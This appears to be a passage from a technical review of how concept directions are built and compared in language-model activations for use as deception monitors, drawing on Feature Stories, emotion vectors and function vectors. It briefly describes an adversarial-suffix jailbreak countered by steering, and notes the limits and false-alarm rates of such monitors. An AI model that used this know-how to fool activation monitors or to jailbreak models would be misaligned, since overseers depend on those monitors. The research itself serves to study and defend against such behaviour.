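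The raw output scores also weaken the claim of equivalence. When the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length to v, the next-token scores moved 54 to 105% as much as when they first added v. If the perpendicular vector had no effect, the scores would not have changed. The shift was 0.47 to 0.73 times the size of the one from replacing v with a random vector, and the paper emphasises that it was smaller. But replacing v moves the activation about 1.41 times as far, so we would expect a ratio of about 0.71 from distance alone. All five ratios for Qwen are between 0.67 and 0.73.

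Even a perfect v₀ would matter to a monitor, because adding it to a probe changes the probe's readings whenever activations vary along v₀, whether or not later layers use that information.

Nguyen and colleagues separated the effect of the examples from that of the estimator by computing two differences in means for mentioning a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. One used reasoning the model had written itself, which a judge model sorted by whether it mentioned the hint. The other used completions filled in from templates.

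| Vectors compared | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two differences in means: model's own reasoning and templates | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.80 |
| Two optimised vectors: target text about this hint and about hints in general | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

When the researchers changed the examples but kept the same estimator, the old and new directions were close in one model and unrelated in another. They also used a different layer in each model (layer 3 in Gemma-3 4B, 9 in Qwen and 15 in Gemma-3 12B), so model size may not be the reason for the difference. Some of it could also be sampling noise, which they did not measure for these vectors.

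The optimised vectors were nearly perpendicular to both averages but pointed in partly similar directions to each other. One possible reason is that gradient descent changes a vector only in ways that affect the output. A difference in means includes everything that differs between two sets of texts, and much of that may have no effect on the next word.

### The negative examples are part of the definition

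Suppose the first entry of an activation measures how pleasant an emotion is and the second how energetic it is. Calm is (1, −1), sadness is (−1, −1) and excitement is (1, 1). Calm minus sadness is (2, 0), which measures only pleasantness. Calm minus excitement is (0, −2), which measures only low energy. A researcher could call either one "the calm direction", even though the two are perpendicular.

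For this reason, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that a direction belongs to a pair, a concept and a named opposite. In their example of calm, if a researcher subtracts the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, the result will largely follow the general axis from negative to positive, and it will shift whenever the list of emotions changes.

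A named opposite fixes the list but can still bring in other differences. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a calm-versus-fear vector and asked it whether the future would be better or worse than today. The answer began "I'm excited to share" and described an innovative journey. Because fear is both unpleasant and agitated, steering away from it adds cheerfulness along with calm.

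The same thing happens across their whole collection of 1,036 pairs. The vectors' largest shared component accounts for 23 to 25% of their combined squared length, depending on the model, and runs roughly from bad to good. In Llama, its cosine is 0.90 with the vector for earning versus breaking trust, and −0.80 with the vector for exploitation versus mutual respect. As an outside check, the researchers built a direction from one-star and five-star Amazon reviews in Qwen3-8B, and its cosine with the average of all the concept vectors was about 0.3.

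A direction for deception as opposed to honesty may therefore partly measure whether behaviour is bad. A team could counter this by including unpleasant messages, such as openly cruel ones, among the honest examples. Including honest mistakes would also help. If every honest transcript is also correct, the direction can separate the groups by detecting false statements, and it may then miss statements that are true but misleading.

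### Anthropic's emotion vectors

Two large projects have used description-generated examples, which a language model writes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm" and "desperate". They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 stories for each emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. Each story was about a paragraph long and featured a character experiencing the emotion. They read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the emotion was present.

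They then ran the stories through the same model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If mₑ is the average for emotion e, the first version of its vector is

uₑ = mₑ − (1/171) Σ mⱼ.

The other emotions thus serve as the negative examples, which is the design that Scherbakov and colleagues criticise.

Some of these vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components p₁ to p_K that together explained half of the variance. They removed those components from each vector:

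vₑ = uₑ − Σ (uₑ·pₖ) pₖ.

For example, if a vector is (2, 1, 2) and neutral texts vary mainly along (0, 0, 1), the cleaned vector is (2, 1, 0). The third entry might reflect how much dialogue a text contains, which could differ between happy and sad stories by accident. Cleaning could also remove part of the emotion if neutral texts happen to vary along it. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without this step.

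Multiplying a vector by the unembedding shows which words it promotes. The vector for "sad" raised the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the one for "desperate" raised "urgent" and "bankrupt". Of the twelve vectors for which the paper lists words, seven have the emotion's own name among the top five. The vector for "calm" is one of the exceptions, and its list includes "relax" but also "enjoyed" and "amusing", as one would expect if the vector partly measured pleasantness.

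The researchers also wrote twelve user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. For "sad", the user's dog died that morning. For "desperate", the user has been out of work for 18 months and has just received an eviction notice. The activation just before Claude's reply generally had a high cosine similarity with the vector for the intended emotion. The vector for "loving" was active on all twelve messages, including the one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues link this to Claude's tendency to reply with empathy, so a reading at this point may reflect the upcoming reply as well as the user's message.

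The vectors also change behaviour. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

The model that writes the stories affects the result. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the method in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, with instructions not to name the emotion, and the researchers ran both sets of stories through both models. In all four combinations, the main axis of the emotion vectors followed human ratings of pleasantness, with correlations that peaked between 0.72 and 0.83. The second axis was much less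 stable. Its correlation with ratings of how energetic an emotion is reached 0.41 to 0.45 with Gemma's stories but at most 0.21 with Apertus's. Both models showed this gap, so the stories are the likely cause.

### Feature Stories

Scherbakov and colleagues applied the approach to 1,036 pairs of opposites, most of them relevant to AI safety, and released the texts as a dataset called Feature Stories. Each pair starts from one or two sentences of guidance, which the researchers drafted with help from language models. The guidance for genuine goal pursuit versus reward hacking, for example, contrasts an agent that works towards the intended objective with one that exploits the reward system for credit.

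Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, turned the guidance into stories in five languages and ten genres, from diaries to news reports. The writing model invented a setup, then wrote two stories from it, one for each side of the pair. Because the two stories share characters and circumstances, these details mostly cancel when the researchers subtract one side's average from the other's. The dataset has 1,000 stories per side, or 2,072,000 in total, and cost about $500 to generate, or 48 cents per pair.

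The researchers computed a difference in means for every pair in each of six models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 9B. They averaged over each story's tokens after the first 50. The table gives the range of medians across the three model families.

| Stories per side | AUROC on stories not used to build the vector | Cosine between two independently built vectors |
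|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 or more | 0.993–1.000 | 0.994–0.995 |

The cosine in the last row compares vectors from two halves of the 1,000 stories. The AUROC in that row comes from a harder test, in which the researchers left out a whole language, genre or writing model and then classified its stories.

A vector built from 8 stories per side already detects its concept well, even though a second set of 8 stories gives a direction about 65 degrees away. Each vector consists of a shared part plus noise that differs between sets. The noise lowers the cosine between the vectors, but it harms detection less because it is spread over thousands of dimensions in which new stories vary little. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a direction is precise.

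The cosines for 8 and 128 stories both fit the formula N/(N + 11), where N is the number of stories per side. The formula predicts 0.96 for 250 stories and 0.98 for 500, but the researchers measured about 0.99 for both. In those two tests they kept the two stories from each setup together, whereas in the smaller tests they sampled each side separately. Matching the stories probably explains the higher values. If so, it improves precision as much as collecting about four times as many unmatched stories.

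Concepts whose two sides use similar words need more stories, because their vectors converge more slowly. Four pairs, three of them obvious choices for a safety monitor, were among the slowest 5% in every model: egoism and altruism, truthfulness and lying, loyalty and betrayal, and goal alignment and goal misgeneralisation.

The vector also depended on which model wrote the stories. Vectors from Qwen's stories and from DeepSeek's had a median cosine of about 0.87, compared with 0.99 for two random halves, although each classified the other's stories with an AUROC of at least 0.993. The corresponding cosines were about 0.95 between one language and the rest and 0.92 between one genre and the rest. Changing the prompt around the story had a smaller effect. For Qwen3-8B, vectors from different prompt formats had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97.

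Tests on text that no model had written for the test gave less clear results. The researchers scored 128,000 chats and 128,000 web passages and kept the 128 highest-scoring texts for each side of each pair. A judge model then checked whether the words that triggered the detector expressed the concept. Every pair had at least one confirmed example in each model family, but only 49 to 54% of the selected texts passed. Some concepts may be so rare that the sample did not contain 128 real examples. Still, a monitor with this error rate would give reviewers about one false alarm for every real case among its highest scores.

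The researchers scored steering out of 2, using the same kind of score as the HyperSteer tests. At the best layer and strength, the three instruction-tuned models averaged between 1.18 and 1.27. These scores are hard to compare with HyperSteer's because the prompts already concerned the theme of each pair. Strong steering also damaged some outputs. When the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards the second concept in each pair at the highest strength, 47% of its answers became heavily repetitive.

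### How much the directions depend on vocabulary

A vector built from stories about admitting mistakes might represent either admission or words such as "sorry". "Sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of those about hiding one.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured how well word counts alone, without a language model, could separate the stories. They counted the words and two-word phrases in each English story, gave more weight to rarer ones, and built a classifier from the difference in means of these weighted counts. Its median AUROC across the 1,036 pairs was 0.986, and 92% of pairs exceeded 0.90. Removing 107 common function words such as "the" lowered the median only to 0.984.

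Word counts do about as well as the activation vectors built from 128 stories, although those vectors had to handle five languages. High accuracy on generated stories therefore cannot show that a vector represents anything beyond vocabulary. The models that wrote the stories avoid the concept's name, and for the median pair no story contains it, but they still use related words that word counts can pick up.

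The researchers then tested whether the vectors depend on those words. For ten pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive English words on each side with fillers such as "thing" and "place", then rebuilt the vectors in Qwen3-8B from the masked stories. At layer 21, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The cosine was 0.91 for the universalism vector and 0.78 for one called "utilitarian push". Masking 60 other words left every cosine at 0.98 or above.

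This shows that most of the ten vectors do not depend on a short list of words. They could still depend on a longer list, because the masking leaves synonyms and related phrases in place, and a model can often guess a masked word from its context. A stricter test would mask more words until the word-only classifier did no better than chance, then rebuild the vector.

A vector built without Mandarin stories can still classify them, even though they share almost no written words with the stories in the other four languages. The vector therefore doesn't just detect particular written words, but it could still respond to the meanings of individual words, because a model may represent "sorry" and its translations similarly.

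Readings at individual tokens suggest that the vectors respond to more than the current word. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the researchers scored each word by how strongly it favours one side of a pair. Near the first layer, the vector's reading at a token had a correlation of 0.36 with the current word's score, but this fell to 0.075 by the output. At layer 22, the reading had a correlation of 0.44 with the scores of the preceding words, and the signal was clearest at punctuation marks. The vectors seem to pick up a running summary of the text that includes its vocabulary.

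Sofroniew and colleagues' test with unnamed emotions leaves a similar gap. The message for "guilty" says the user feels terrible, and the one for "desperate" mentions lost savings, which is close in meaning to "bankrupt", a word the "desperate" vector promotes. The researchers ran a stricter test in which they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain. The emotion vectors' readings changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous. No emotional word had changed, so the vectors must have responded to what the number meant.

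Scherbakov and colleagues repeated this test with Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup, using a message about steps walked as a control. They searched all 1,036 vectors for the ones with the largest drug response after subtracting the response to steps. The chosen vectors' response rose with the dose and barely changed with the number of steps, but the selection method partly guaranteed this pattern.

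Their jailbreak experiment is better evidence. To make the model comply with a harmful request, an automated attack added a string of apparently meaningless tokens. The string contained no readable words for a concept, but it moved activations towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation". The researchers picked the five vectors along which activations shifted most in each model and steered against the shift. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the average harmfulness of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.527 to 0.079, while steering with random vectors reduced it to 0.377. In Llama, harmfulness fell from 0.340 to 0.201, and random vectors had almost no effect. It hardly changed in Gemma, where the attack had rarely worked.

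The words a vector promotes are also a poor guide to what it represents. If we list the 20 words that each model's vector for a concept promotes most, the words shared by two models' lists make up, on average, only 2.8% of the distinct words on the two lists. Yet the pattern of which concepts resemble each other is very similar across models, with a median correlation of 0.987 for a concept's similarities to all the others.

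The most relevant pair for a deception monitor is truthfulness and lying. The word-only classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.834 on this pair's English stories, so word choice distinguishes the two less well than it does for most concepts. The resulting vector is therefore less likely to be only a vocabulary detector, but the direction is also harder to estimate. This pair was not among the ten in the masking test.

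## Measuring whether two directions agree

Suppose a team builds one deception direction from the word and another from labelled transcripts, and finds a cosine of 0.40 between them. The directions may really differ, or they may be the same direction with noise in one of the estimates. To find out, the team needs to know what cosine to expect between two unrelated directions and between two noisy estimates of the same direction. It also needs to compare the directions as detectors and as steering vectors.

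### Matching the layer, token and baseline

Both directions should come from the same layer. Yao and colleagues point out that having the same number of entries does not make activations from different layers comparable entry by entry. Comparing directions is also safer in the residual stream than in the queries and keys of an attention head, whose products determine how much each token attends to the others. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves those products and the model's behavior unchanged, but it changes the cosines between query directions.

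The two directions should also come from matching token positions. A word direction usually comes from a single token, while an example direction is often averaged over a long passage. A team that cannot avoid this mismatch can build the example direction twice, once from the last token and once from the average, to see how much the position matters.

The baseline also matters, because the component that all activations share makes unrelated words look alike, as with "happy" and "gondola". It can also hide a match. Suppose the raw activation for "deception" is (10, 1, 0) and the average activation across words is (10, 0, 0). A difference in means cancels the shared component, so the direction from the transcripts might be (0, 1, 0). Its cosine with the raw activation is only 0.10, but subtracting the average from that activation raises the cosine to 1.

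Ideally, the two directions also use the same contrast. If the direction from transcripts is deceptive minus honest, its closest counterpart from words is "deception" minus "honesty". Subtracting an average of unrelated words instead would leave the word direction with whatever deception and honesty have in common, such as a connection with communication.

### Chance level and ceiling

The cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each. The squared entries of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The direction's cosine with the first coordinate axis is its first entry, which has a typical size of about 1/√d. Its cosine with any other fixed direction has the same typical size. For d = 2,304, the size used in Gemma-2 2B, this is about 0.02.

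Concept directions are not random, however, so the cosine between two of them can easily exceed 0.02. Scherbakov and colleagues calculated that their 1,036 concept vectors in Qwen3-8B spread over the equivalent of only 10.3 dimensions. This implies a typical (root mean square) cosine of about 0.31 between different concepts, 20 times the level for random directions in that model. Related concepts can have much higher cosines, such as 0.94 between the vectors for warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference.

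A better test of the word direction for deception is to also compare it with example directions for other concepts. If its cosine is 0.40 with the direction from deception transcripts but 0.35 with the direction from transcripts sorted by rudeness, little of the match is specific to deception.

Split-half agreement sets the ceiling for the cosine between two directions. To measure it, a team randomly divides its examples into two halves, builds a direction from each, and takes the cosine between them, ideally averaging over many random splits. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* did this with patient records and compared the cosine between its directions for false negatives and false positives with the split-half agreement rather than with 1.

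For a difference in means, a formula predicts this agreement. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives it as

r ≈ 1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²)).

Here n is the number of examples per class before splitting, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the standard deviation of a single entry within a class. Agreement rises with more examples or better-separated classes. In simulations with d = 2,304, n = 128 and ρ = 4, the average agreement was 0.182, with a standard deviation of 0.020, and the formula predicts 0.182. Varshney also tested the formula on a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, built from 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. Agreement between the halves ranged from 0.979 to 0.994 across layers, and every prediction was within 0.001 of the measured value.

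This curve has the same form as N/(N + 11), which fits the smaller Feature Stories samples, where N is the number of stories per side in each of the two sets. For refusal, the constant would be between 0.8 and 2.8 instead of 11, so a stable direction for refusal needs far fewer examples than one for a typical concept in that dataset.

Even a very high cosine is hard to interpret without a ceiling. Varshney discusses a published cosine of 0.996 between a model's refusal direction before and after quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision. The researchers did not report how many prompts they used for this comparison. With 512 prompts per class, two estimates of an unchanged direction would agree at about 0.992 or 0.997, depending on how the separation measured in the small Qwen model carries over to the larger one, so the published figure could be above or below the ceiling.

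The two halves of the examples must not overlap. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and compared vectors from small samples with a reference built from 500 pairs of examples. For most behaviours, vectors built from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the reference. But the 100 pairs were among the 500, and the larger sample is much less noisy, and both facts raise the cosine. If the errors of different pairs are independent, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to only about 0.76 between vectors built from two separate sets of 100.

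### Correcting for noise

The ceiling also lets us estimate what the cosine would be without noise. Each direction can be written as v = t + e, where t is the direction that unlimited examples would give and e is the error from using a finite sample. If the errors average to zero and are independent, the product v₁·v₂ stays close to t₁·t₂. But the errors make each vector longer, since |v|² ≈ |t|² + |e|².

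Two directions built the same way from separate samples share t but not e, so their agreement is

r = |t|² / (|t|² + |e|²).

The length of t is therefore about √r times the length of v. Dividing the product by the true lengths instead of the inflated ones gives

true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the agreements for the two recipes. Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904, and *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies it when comparing how irrelevant context affects different language models.

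We can now correct the observed cosine of 0.40 for noise. A direction computed from one fixed word and baseline has no sampling noise, so r₁ = 1. If the example direction has an agreement of 0.45, which is within the range for 8 Feature Stories per side, the ceiling is √0.45 ≈ 0.67, the cosine a perfect match would show. The corrected cosine is then 0.40/0.67 ≈ 0.60. The directions are closer than they first appeared, but noise explains only part of the gap.

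*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) compares neural recordings from people, which contain measurement noise, with a vision model's output for a fixed set of images, which does not. The correction therefore again uses only one reliability, that of the recordings. With a reliability of 0.732, an observed correlation of 0.390 is corrected to 0.390/√0.732 = 0.456.

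The agreement must be between directions built from as many examples as the direction being compared. If the team's direction uses all 16 stories per side, but 0.45 is the cosine between directions built from halves of 8, the full direction is more reliable than the half-size ones. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), adjusts for this and raises the agreement to 0.62. The ceiling is then 0.79, and the corrected cosine is only 0.51.

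When both directions come from the same texts, their errors are not independent, as the correction assumes they are. Varshney built refusal directions from the same 89 prompts per class in the original Qwen model and in a copy with 8-bit weights. The two directions had a cosine of 0.9999, while directions built from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of only 0.983 within either model. Applying the correction, with the Spearman–Brown step, gives about 1.01, which is impossible for a cosine. The result is too high because the two directions shared most of their errors, so noise lowered their cosine less than the formula assumes. With 4-bit weights, the cosine with the original direction was 0.965, three standard deviations below the 0.980 between directions from separate halves within the 4-bit model. Shared errors could only have raised the cosine, so this is good evidence that the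 direction had changed.

The correction also cannot remove errors that would remain with more examples of the same kind. If all the deceptive transcripts are sales calls, the directions built from each half share the same error and still agree well. In Feature Stories, vectors built from text by different models agreed less than vectors built from random halves. A team can get a more realistic ceiling by splitting its examples by source, such as reviewer or product, as well as at random.

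A word direction has a similar weakness, because "deceit" or "dishonesty" would have given a somewhat different vector. If directions from synonyms agree at 0.80, the team could use that value as r₁, which raises the corrected cosine in the example from 0.60 to 0.67. This is only a rough check, because synonyms are not random samples of a concept.

The correction is unreliable when agreement is very low. For example, an agreement of 0.05 gives a ceiling of 0.22, but if the real agreement could be between 0.03 and 0.07, the ceiling could be between 0.17 and 0.26. In that case, collecting more examples is better than correcting.

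### Coordinates and the causal inner product

Even without noise, a change of units can alter the cosine between a probe and a steering vector. A change of coordinates can also alter the cosine between two word directions. Suppose a model has four words, with unembedding rows (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The male-to-female direction is (1, 0) and the English-to-French direction is (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71.

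Now replace every row (x, y) with (x − y, y) and every final activation (a, b) with (a, a + b). All scores stay the same, because

(x − y)a + y(a + b) = xa + yb.

The model makes the same predictions, but the two directions are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Park and colleagues argue that the training objective does not favor either set of coordinates, because it depends only on the predicted probabilities.

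One way to choose an inner product, which multiplies two vectors to give a number, is to require that the directions for causally separable concepts be perpendicular. Concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since all four combinations exist as words. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be changed in both ways at once. An inner product that gives 0 for every causally separable pair is called a causal inner product.

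To find one, they assume that knowing whether a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French tells us almost nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. This leads to

⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. In the four-word model, this product is 0 for gender and language in both sets of coordinates. Other formulas would also satisfy the requirement, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among them, so they use the simplest.

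Their theory also provides a way to compare a word direction u from the unembedding with a direction v from final-layer activations. Applying the steering correction to u turns it into Σ⁻¹u, which gives

causal cosine = u·v / √((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣv)).

The numerator is the ordinary dot product, and only the lengths in the denominator are measured differently. Unlike the ordinary cosine, the result stays the same under any change of coordinates that leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

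In LLaMA-2 7B, most pairs of the 27 concept directions tested were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, and many of the exceptions made sense. For instance, the capitalisation direction overlapped with the direction for every language pair except French and Spanish, which have similar capitalisation rules.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that near-perpendicular results like these are weak evidence. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ amounts to whitening, which rescales the space so that the unembedding rows vary equally in every direction. This pushes all rows towards being perpendicular, regardless of what their tokens mean. Whitening can make them exactly perpendicular if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random vectors in such large spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway.

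The critics tested this using code and settings from follow-up work by Park and co-authors on categories such as animals and mammals. The direction for joy words was nearly perpendicular to the one for sadness, though one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. The same pattern appeared with made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and with an unembedding filled with random numbers. A near-zero causal cosine therefore does not show that a model treats two concepts as independent, and the model could even represent them as opposites.

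Departures from zero are more informative. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in three models. They accept that whitening alone can make directions nearly perpendicular, so they focus on the pairs that still overlap. They find that this overlap follows known similarities between languages.

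When comparing a direction built from a word with one built from examples, a high causal cosine is meaningful, but a low one is much less so. The theory covers only the final layer, so it does not justify using Σ for directions from middle layers.

### Comparing scores, labels and steering effects

The most direct way to compare two detectors is to score the same inputs with both and correlate the results. For directions v and w, the correlation is

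vᵀCw / √((vᵀCv)(wᵀCw)),

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations on those inputs. This has the same form as a cosine, but the inputs determine how much each part of the space counts. If a change of coordinates leaves both detectors' scores the same, it leaves the correlation the same too. The inputs should resemble what the monitor will see in use, because a different set of texts would change C.

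Suppose the first entry of an activation measures false statements and the second measures withheld information. One detector uses the direction (1, 0) and the other uses (0, 1), so the two directions are perpendicular.

| Transcript | Activation | Score on (1, 0) | Score on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, mostly lies | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| Deceptive, mostly omissions | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 |
| Honest, with a small error | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
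| Honest, with a small omission | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 1.5, both detectors classify all four transcripts correctly and have an AUROC of 1. Their scores have a correlation of 0.6 overall but −1 within each class, so they agree about which transcripts are deceptive but rank the transcripts within each class in opposite orders. A new transcript at (0, 3), which contains no false statements but withholds a lot, like Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend, would score 0 on the first detector and 3 on the second. The team should therefore calculate correlations within each class as well as overall, and read the transcripts on which the detectors differ most.

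Another test is to measure each direction's AUROC on the other's labels. The example direction's labels are the reviewers' labels on transcripts not used to build it. The word direction comes with no labels, so someone has to label a fresh set of texts using the definition. If the word direction does well on those texts but poorly on the reviewers' transcripts, the reviewers may have applied a different standard from the one in the definition.

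AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay the same even when a monitor with a fixed threshold becomes less accurate. In a simulation by Varshney, shifting all of a detector's scores by the same amount left its AUROC at 0.804 but cut its accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal weakened relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37%. Plotting one detector's scores against the other's can help distinguish the two cases, since a constant shift moves the line while a weaker signal flattens it.

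The last test is to steer with one direction and measure the effect associated with the other. The effect has to be measured at a later layer or, better, in the model's output. Measuring it at the layer where the first direction was added only gives the cosine again, because adding a vector of length 5 raises the reading along the second direction by exactly 5 times the cosine.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, use a design that would also work for comparing directions built from words and from examples. They built vectors from text and from images in models that generate both, then used each vector to steer both kinds of output. A judge model compared steered with unsteered outputs and picked the one that showed more of the concept. The researchers averaged each vector's success over a range of steering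 strengths. They then calculated "recovery", which for images is the text vector's average success divided by the image vector's, and for text is the reverse. In the UniAR model, steering in the middle layers gave an average recovery of 84% on images and 74% on text.

The ratio can mislead when the vector in the denominator is weak. In two other models, the recovery of text vectors on images averaged 110% and 120%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mostly to poor image vectors, which scored 0.44 and 0.43 out of 1, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A team should report both raw effects alongside the ratio, and test random vectors of the same length to check that the effect depends on the direction.

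The table sets out how far a team can go with each result.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Low cosine, low ceiling | The example direction is too noisy to judge | Whether the directions differ |
| Cosine clearly below a high ceiling | The directions differ | Whether they flag different cases |
| Cosine close to a high ceiling | No difference detected with this many examples | Whether both contain the same mistake |
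| Causal cosine near 0 | Very little | Whether the model treats the concepts as independent |
| High correlation of scores | Similar rankings on inputs of this kind | Rankings on other inputs, and where to set the threshold |
| High AUROC on each other's labels | Each direction detects the other's cases in these datasets | Whether they make the same errors |
| Similar, clearly non-zero steering effects | Similar influence on the behaviour measured | Whether either direction is a good detector |

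## Comparing instructions with demonstrations of the same task

A user can tell a language model what to do with an instruction, such as "give the capital of the country", or with a few solved examples, called demonstrations, such as "Chile: Santiago; France: Paris". Either way, the model should answer "Cairo" when the query is "Egypt". Because both prompts specify the same task with the same right answers, comparing the vectors they produce is the closest language-model research comes to a controlled test of words against examples.

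This comparison still differs from the choice a safety team faces. The vectors represent a task the model performs, such as finding an antonym, rather than a property of a text, such as being deceptive. The examples also appear together in one prompt, whereas a team building a monitor would run each labelled transcript through the model separately.

### Extracting a function vector from demonstrations

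In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many prompts that demonstrated antonyms and averaged the activations at the last token. When they added this average while the model processed a new word without demonstrations, the model produced an antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

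Their recipe has three steps. The first is to average each head's output over prompts that demonstrate the task. If a_h(p) is the output of head h at the last token of prompt p, and the model answers n such prompts correctly, the average for task t is

ā_h(t) = (1/n) Σ a_h(pᵢ).

The second step measures whether the head matters. The researchers shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that Chile might go with Paris and France with Santiago, which leaves the model with little idea of the task. They then run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with ā_h(t), and record how much the probability of the right answer rises:

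effect(h) = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer).

If the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's effect is 0.06. They average this over many prompts and tasks and rank the heads. The third step adds up the average outputs of the top heads:

v(t) = Σ ā_h(t), summed over the top heads.

The result is the function vector for task t. Every task uses the same heads (10 in GPT-J and 20 in Llama 2 7B), so the vectors for two tasks differ only in what those heads output. The method uses the shuffled prompts only to choose the heads and subtracts nothing from the sum. A function vector can therefore contain whatever those heads output on prompts of that kind, including information about the prompt's layout.

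Across six tasks, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on queries without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5%, while adding the plain average of activations raised it to only 9.5%. The function vector raised Llama 2 70B's accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the models answered correctly when given ten demonstrations. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a sentence about what a word means, adding the vector raised the rate of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

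In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled heads in 12 models and found that learning from demonstrations depends mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models.

### Extracting one from instructions

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues applied the same method to instructions. They needed instructions for 50 datasets, with tasks ranging from antonyms and translation to picking the last of five words. They showed sets of demonstrations to Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model than the ones under study, and asked it to infer the task and write prompts for it. This produced up to about 200 short and 200 longer instructions per task. For each task and model, they kept the five that gave the highest accuracy.

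Here a model wrote the descriptions from the examples, whereas usually the examples are generated from a description. Some of the descriptions misstated the task. In one dataset, the task is to pick the abstract word from a list of objects, but one generated instruction asked for "a verb or an action". Selecting instructions by accuracy filters out many of these errors, but it only ensures that an instruction leads to the right answers, not that it means the same as the demonstrations.

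An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the researchers replaced it with three kinds of uninformative text of similar length and probability: strings of unrelated tokens, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They then averaged the heads' effects over all three. They kept the rest of the method the same, with 100 prompts for each average, 25 for each effect, and the top 20 heads in the sum. They tested 12 models from the Llama and OLMo families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and focused on four: Llama-3.2 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, each before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and converse.

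In the best models, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy on a bare query from below 20% to above 50%. Writing the instruction in the prompt gave much higher accuracy: 83% in the post-trained 3B model and 85% in the 8B one. The vector therefore captures only part of what an instruction provides.

Demonstration vectors did even better in their own test, where the prompt contained ten demonstrations with shuffled answers. Each kind of vector was less accurate in the other's test, and instruction vectors lost more accuracy. Even a bare query and a prompt with shuffled answers therefore seem to require somewhat different vectors.

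### Adding both vectors

If instructions and demonstrations provide different information, a model given both vectors should do better than a model given only one. Davidson and colleagues added both at the same layer, a third of the way through the network, and accuracy rose in three of their four main models. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, for which that layer was a poor choice.

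Davidson and colleagues also tested whether combining the two vectors helps simply because it changes the activation more than adding one does. To check, they added one vector twice. In some models and tests, this worked as well as combining the two, or better. That happened less often when they picked the best layer for each model, or when they tested each vector in the other's setting. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the two vectors carrying different information, but they leave open how much.

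### Shared heads

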